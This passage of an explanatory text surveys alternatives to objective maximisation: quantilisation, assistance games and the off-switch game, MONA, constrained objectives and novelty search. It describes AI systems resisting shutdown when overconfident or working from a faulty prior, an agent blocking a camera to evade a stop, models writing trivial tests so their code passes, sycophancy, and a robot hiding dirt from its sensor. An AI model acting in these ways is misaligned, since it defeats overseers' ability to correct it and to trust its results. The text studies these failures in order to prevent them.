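| 0.01 | 10% | £100,000 | 9.0 |
| 0.001 (maximising) | 100% | £1,000,000 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the system gets most of the benefit of optimising, and the expected damage is ten times the base figure. Trying ten policies at random and keeping the best carries the same 1% risk, but its average true value is only 9.0. Taylor proved more generally that quantilising with q = 0.1 gets the highest expected score of any rule that never makes an action more than ten times as likely.

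The drift penalty in feedback training also keeps a model near its starting behaviour, but it sets no such limit. In the earlier example, training with a weak penalty raised the share of answers that flattered the user from 1% to 99.6%. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could not raise it above 10%, however much the reward model overrated flattery.

An agent told simply to reach a good enough score might do so by building another agent that maximises. A quantiliser would rarely do this if people rarely do, because its base distribution would give that action a very low probability.

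### When quantilising fails

The guarantee weakens when the system makes many choices in a row. If it quantilises each of 20 decisions separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of 20 actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as before. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then the system can't easily respond to events. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, though the algorithm has to assume that the hidden costs are independent.

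The method also protects only against unscored harms, and it can remove unscored benefits. Suppose a quantiliser copies chauffeurs and ranks their trips by punctuality. Trips on which a chauffeur stopped to help an injured cyclist will all fall outside the top tenth, so the system will never stop to help. *When to use quantilization* analyses such cases. If the objective can miss unlimited good as well as unlimited harm, only exact imitation of the base behaviour has any guarantee.

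Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. An agent that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilisers used the same proxy to rank recordings of people controlling the robot, and imitated the highest-ranked ones.

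The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation of all the recordings only at hopping, where the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was clearly better. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car between two hills and at pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. A small q also leaves few recordings to learn from, since 1% of the 3,835 hopping recordings is only 38.

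The greatest drawback of a quantiliser is that it is unlikely to discover very rare solutions. If one human attempt in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantiliser is unlikely to find the cure unless q is about a billionth. The bound then allows a billion times the base level of harm, so it gives almost no protection. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers because of their results on small errors in an objective, and the theorem on limited optimisation described earlier supports the general idea. But a designer still has to choose q, and the safe choice depends on how harmful the base behaviour is, which may be hard to measure.

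*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a newer method for language models, which lowers the scores of unusual answers instead. When a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best, the method subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, and the penalty is larger for less typical answers. If a strange answer scores 1.0 with a penalty of 0.5, and an ordinary one scores 0.8 with a penalty of 0.1, the ordinary answer wins by 0.7 to 0.5. This should help with answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, but it would do little about flattery, which is common in ordinary answers.

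### A machine that is unsure what people want

A quantiliser follows a fixed objective less closely than a maximiser would, whereas an assistance game gives the machine an objective it doesn't fully know. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine begins with a prior, meaning a probability for each thing the person might want, and updates it by watching the person act. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

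In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes the person. In an assistance game, the person knows the machine is watching and may act differently to teach it. The machine may also do better by asking a question than by guessing.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very simple game to show why uncertainty might make a machine easier to control. A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

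Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to +10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a person who always chooses correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should not disable its off switch, because it can learn from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

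The next table also includes a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect person | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60% confidence, the robot should defer even to the imperfect person, but at 95% it does better to disable the switch, because the person is then more likely to stop a good plan by mistake than to catch a bad one. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot will accept oversight only from someone who never makes a mistake.

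Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to a person. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the same calculation that justifies ignoring the toddler would lead an overconfident robot to ignore an adult who was right.

### If the prior is wrong

The robot's willingness to wait depends on its own beliefs, so an error in those beliefs can make it unwilling to wait. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option. The risky option is worth 2 for half of all people and −50 for the other half, and the robot doesn't know which kind of person it is serving. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error changes the −50 to +54.

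A faulty robot assigns the risky option a value of either 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the person tells it. Adding an instruction to shut down makes no difference, because shutting down is worth only 0. One robot in twenty is both faulty and serving someone who will lose 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for it because no outcome is worth more than 2. The robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, but not about its own mistaken assumption.

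A shutdown mechanism that works regardless of the robot's calculations does better. The person asks for the safe option and shuts down any robot that starts on the risky one. Nine robots in ten deliver a value of 1 and the tenth delivers 0, for an average of 0.9. This mechanism still fails if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. Rewarding the robot for shutting down has problems too. If the reward is large, a sound robot will shut itself down to get it. If the reward exactly matches the value the robot expects from carrying on, any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

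Carey argues that an off switch is meant for occasions when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having sensible beliefs. A defender of assistance games could reply that designers should give the robot a prior broad enough to include such mistakes. That would help, but nobody can list every way a description of human values might be wrong, and calculating with such a prior would be impractical. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

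In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell acknowledges that the results depend on assumptions about the prior. He also lists problems that remain even when the prior is right. A machine that serves several people has to weigh their interests, and some people have cruel preferences. Preferences also change, so it might be easier for a machine to change what people want than to provide it.

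### Building houses with a hidden plan

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain 1 point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each change that takes it further away.

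An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong, so it got more reward by leaving the work to the person it was meant to help. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped a little, but they warned that it could teach an assistant to stop the person from building.

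AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, whose search requires the result of each move to be known. In this game the result depends on the hidden plan and on what the person does next, so the network learns to predict both. The search then uses those predictions to choose where to place or remove blocks. The researchers trained AssistanceZero with a simulated person. To make one, they recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a network to imitate them, and added some planning so that the simulated person built at a human pace.

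| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also found AssistanceZero more helpful than the imitation-trained assistant, rating it 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7. A human expert scored 4.0. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

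The experiment shows that a machine can act usefully while it is still learning what someone wants, in a game far too large for earlier methods. It doesn't address the objection about wrong priors, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The game also had no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought was hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

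They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions. It wouldn't be rewarded for fooling the user, but it would still be rewarded for fooling the judge, so the judge's quality would matter as much as it does in other training with automatic graders.

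### Scoring actions instead of results

In an assistance game, the machine still chooses actions for their consequences. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that score outcomes with objectives that score the actions themselves. Imitation is the most familiar example of the second kind. A network trained to predict what a person would do next is not scored on the consequences of its prediction, so training does not reward it for finding a clever route to some result.

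Imitation also produces errors, however. In the Minecraft experiments, the network that best predicted people's individual actions completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes when it built alone, while people completed 95%. A small mistake puts the network in a situation that its training data rarely covered, where it is more likely to make another. The network completed 91% when the researchers added some optimisation of results, in the form of a search for actions that brought the house closer to the plan.

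Training a system on approval is less restrictive than training it to copy what a person did. The system proposes a step, and an overseer scores how sensible it looks. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval but no credit for later rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 between steps. The overseer supplies the foresight by judging whether a step is likely to lead to a good outcome.

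Suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits both steps with the point, so it reinforces writing tests that almost any program would pass. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests before the program is written, perhaps giving 0.9 to thorough tests and 0.2 to trivial ones. Easy tests may still help the program pass, but the test-writing step receives none of the reward for that.

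Farquhar and colleagues used a two-step coding task much like this one. Ordinary training led the model to exploit its control over the tests, and MONA prevented this. In another experiment, a simulated agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop the agent after the first box. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera's view with one box so that it could deliver more. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended. In both cases, the researchers did not have to detect the trick to prevent it.

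MONA works only against tricks that take more than one step. If a single answer fools the overseer, it earns approval immediately, and training reinforces it. The ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic were scores for single answers, so removing credit for later steps would not have made flattery less rewarding. The overseer also has to score each step without waiting to see the result. Otherwise the score depends on the result, and training again rewards the agent for planning for it.

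The drawback is that the system can't do much that its overseer fails to appreciate. An overseer scoring AlphaGo's moves by human standards would probably have marked down Move 37. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But a designer who relies on approval needs an overseer who can recognise the right research steps in advance.

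This limitation may be acceptable for many jobs. A company that wants software maintained in a way its engineers understand loses little if the agent never surprises them. The loss would be much greater in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm a strange proof that no overseer would have encouraged.

### Several objectives and limits

Another approach still optimises results but scores each part of what people want separately. Vamplew and colleagues point out a practical advantage, apart from the philosophical objections to a single number. A driving agent that receives separate rewards for comfort and speed can learn about both, even while one matters more. If the next passenger is in a hurry, the agent can switch to a faster style almost at once. An agent trained on one combined number has no record of how much of it came from comfort, so it may have to learn again.

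Designers can also maximise one quantity while keeping another below a limit. A taxi might earn as much as possible with no more than one hard braking in every 1,000 trips. A common method turns the limit into a price and trains on

reward − λ × cost

where λ is adjustable. If the cost is above the limit, λ goes up and the penalty gets stronger. If the cost is below the limit, λ comes down. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes this as one way to retrain language models that have learned to hack their rewards. It first estimates which part of the reward comes from hacking, and then sets a ceiling on that part.

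With a fixed λ, a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty, as 40 overtaking manoeuvres outweighed a crash in the earlier highway example. A limit of this kind instead uses an adjustable λ, which keeps rising until the average amount of unwanted behaviour meets the limit. Training then gives the system no incentive to reduce that behaviour further, so a 1% limit on flattering answers still permits flattery in one answer out of 100.

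Osei tried a penalty on the simulated cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs. The penalty was 1 for each patch the robot covered, plus 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Osei multiplied this penalty by a fixed weight, λ = 2, so covering a patch gained 1 point from the sensor and lost 2. The robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. The demonstrations were essential, because in an earlier version the software gradually overwrote them and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the original.

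| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches put in the bin (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |

The sensor scores are identical, so someone who looked only at the sensor would have seen no improvement. The penalised robot stopped hiding dirt and put half of it in the bin. Osei says it also stopped abandoning dirt it had picked up, but the paper's figures show a remaining cost of 1, so the robot ended the episode still carrying a piece.

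Discounting may have contributed to this. The robot gains its point as soon as it picks up dirt, while the penalty for failing to deliver comes only at the end. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Osei used, a penalty of 2 that is 20 steps away counts for 2 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.72. Picking up dirt early enough was therefore worth more than leaving it on the floor, even if the robot never delivered it.

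A strict limit would give a stronger guarantee. In this small world, every patch that stops looking dirty has been covered, carried off and abandoned, or put in the bin, so the number of patches cleared from the sensor's view equals the number properly cleaned plus the cost. If the software ended the episode before the cost could exceed 1, a robot that cleared three patches from view would have properly cleaned at least two. Osei has proved this but has not yet trained a robot under such a limit.

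The proof works because Osei knew every way the robot could cheat. If it could also unplug the camera, the cost function would not include that, and the sum would no longer hold. Likewise, a taxi company might limit hard braking but forget to prohibit cutting through a playground. Limits are useful for failures that people can name, such as spending above a budget or opening a forbidden file. Writing a complete set of limits is the original specification problem again, though it can be easier to say what a system must not do than to value everything it might achieve.

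### Searching without a goal

The most radical proposal is to stop measuring progress towards the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed it for problems in which following an objective gets the search stuck. In their best-known experiment, they used simulated evolution to try to produce a controller that could steer a robot through a maze. The natural score is how close the robot gets to the exit, but this misleads the search when a dead end lies right beside the exit and the correct route first leads away from it. Robots that enter the dead end then score higher than robots that start along the correct route.

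Novelty search ignores the exit and favours robots that finish where earlier robots did not. It measures a robot's novelty by the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest earlier ones. If the two nearest points are 1 and 3 metres away, the robot's novelty is 2. If they are 6 and 8 metres away, it is 7. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another robot that finishes there has a novelty near zero, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze.

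On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers opened the outer wall, because a robot could then always find somewhere new by wandering further.

Novelty is still a number that the search is designed to raise, though the measure changes as the search goes on and doesn't describe success. Lehman and Stanley also chose to measure difference by where the robots finished, which is closely related to the task. If they had compared how many left turns each robot made, the search might have produced thousands of different behaviours that all kept the robot near the start. They also still needed to know where the exit was to recognise a robot that had reached it.

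In less well-defined work, people have to recognise which results are worth keeping. Stanley and his colleagues ran a website called Picbreeder, where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. One visitor found a picture of a car among the descendants of an alien face. Nobody had been trying to breed a car, and a search that scored pictures by their likeness to a car would probably have discarded the alien face.

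Choosing among pictures takes little effort, and a bad picture does no harm. But an agent searching for new behaviour with access to real computers would try harmful actions as readily as useful ones, so the search should run in a simulation or some other place where mistakes are harmless. People would then have to review the results and decide what to use. If they trained a model to make those choices, the search would have an objective again.
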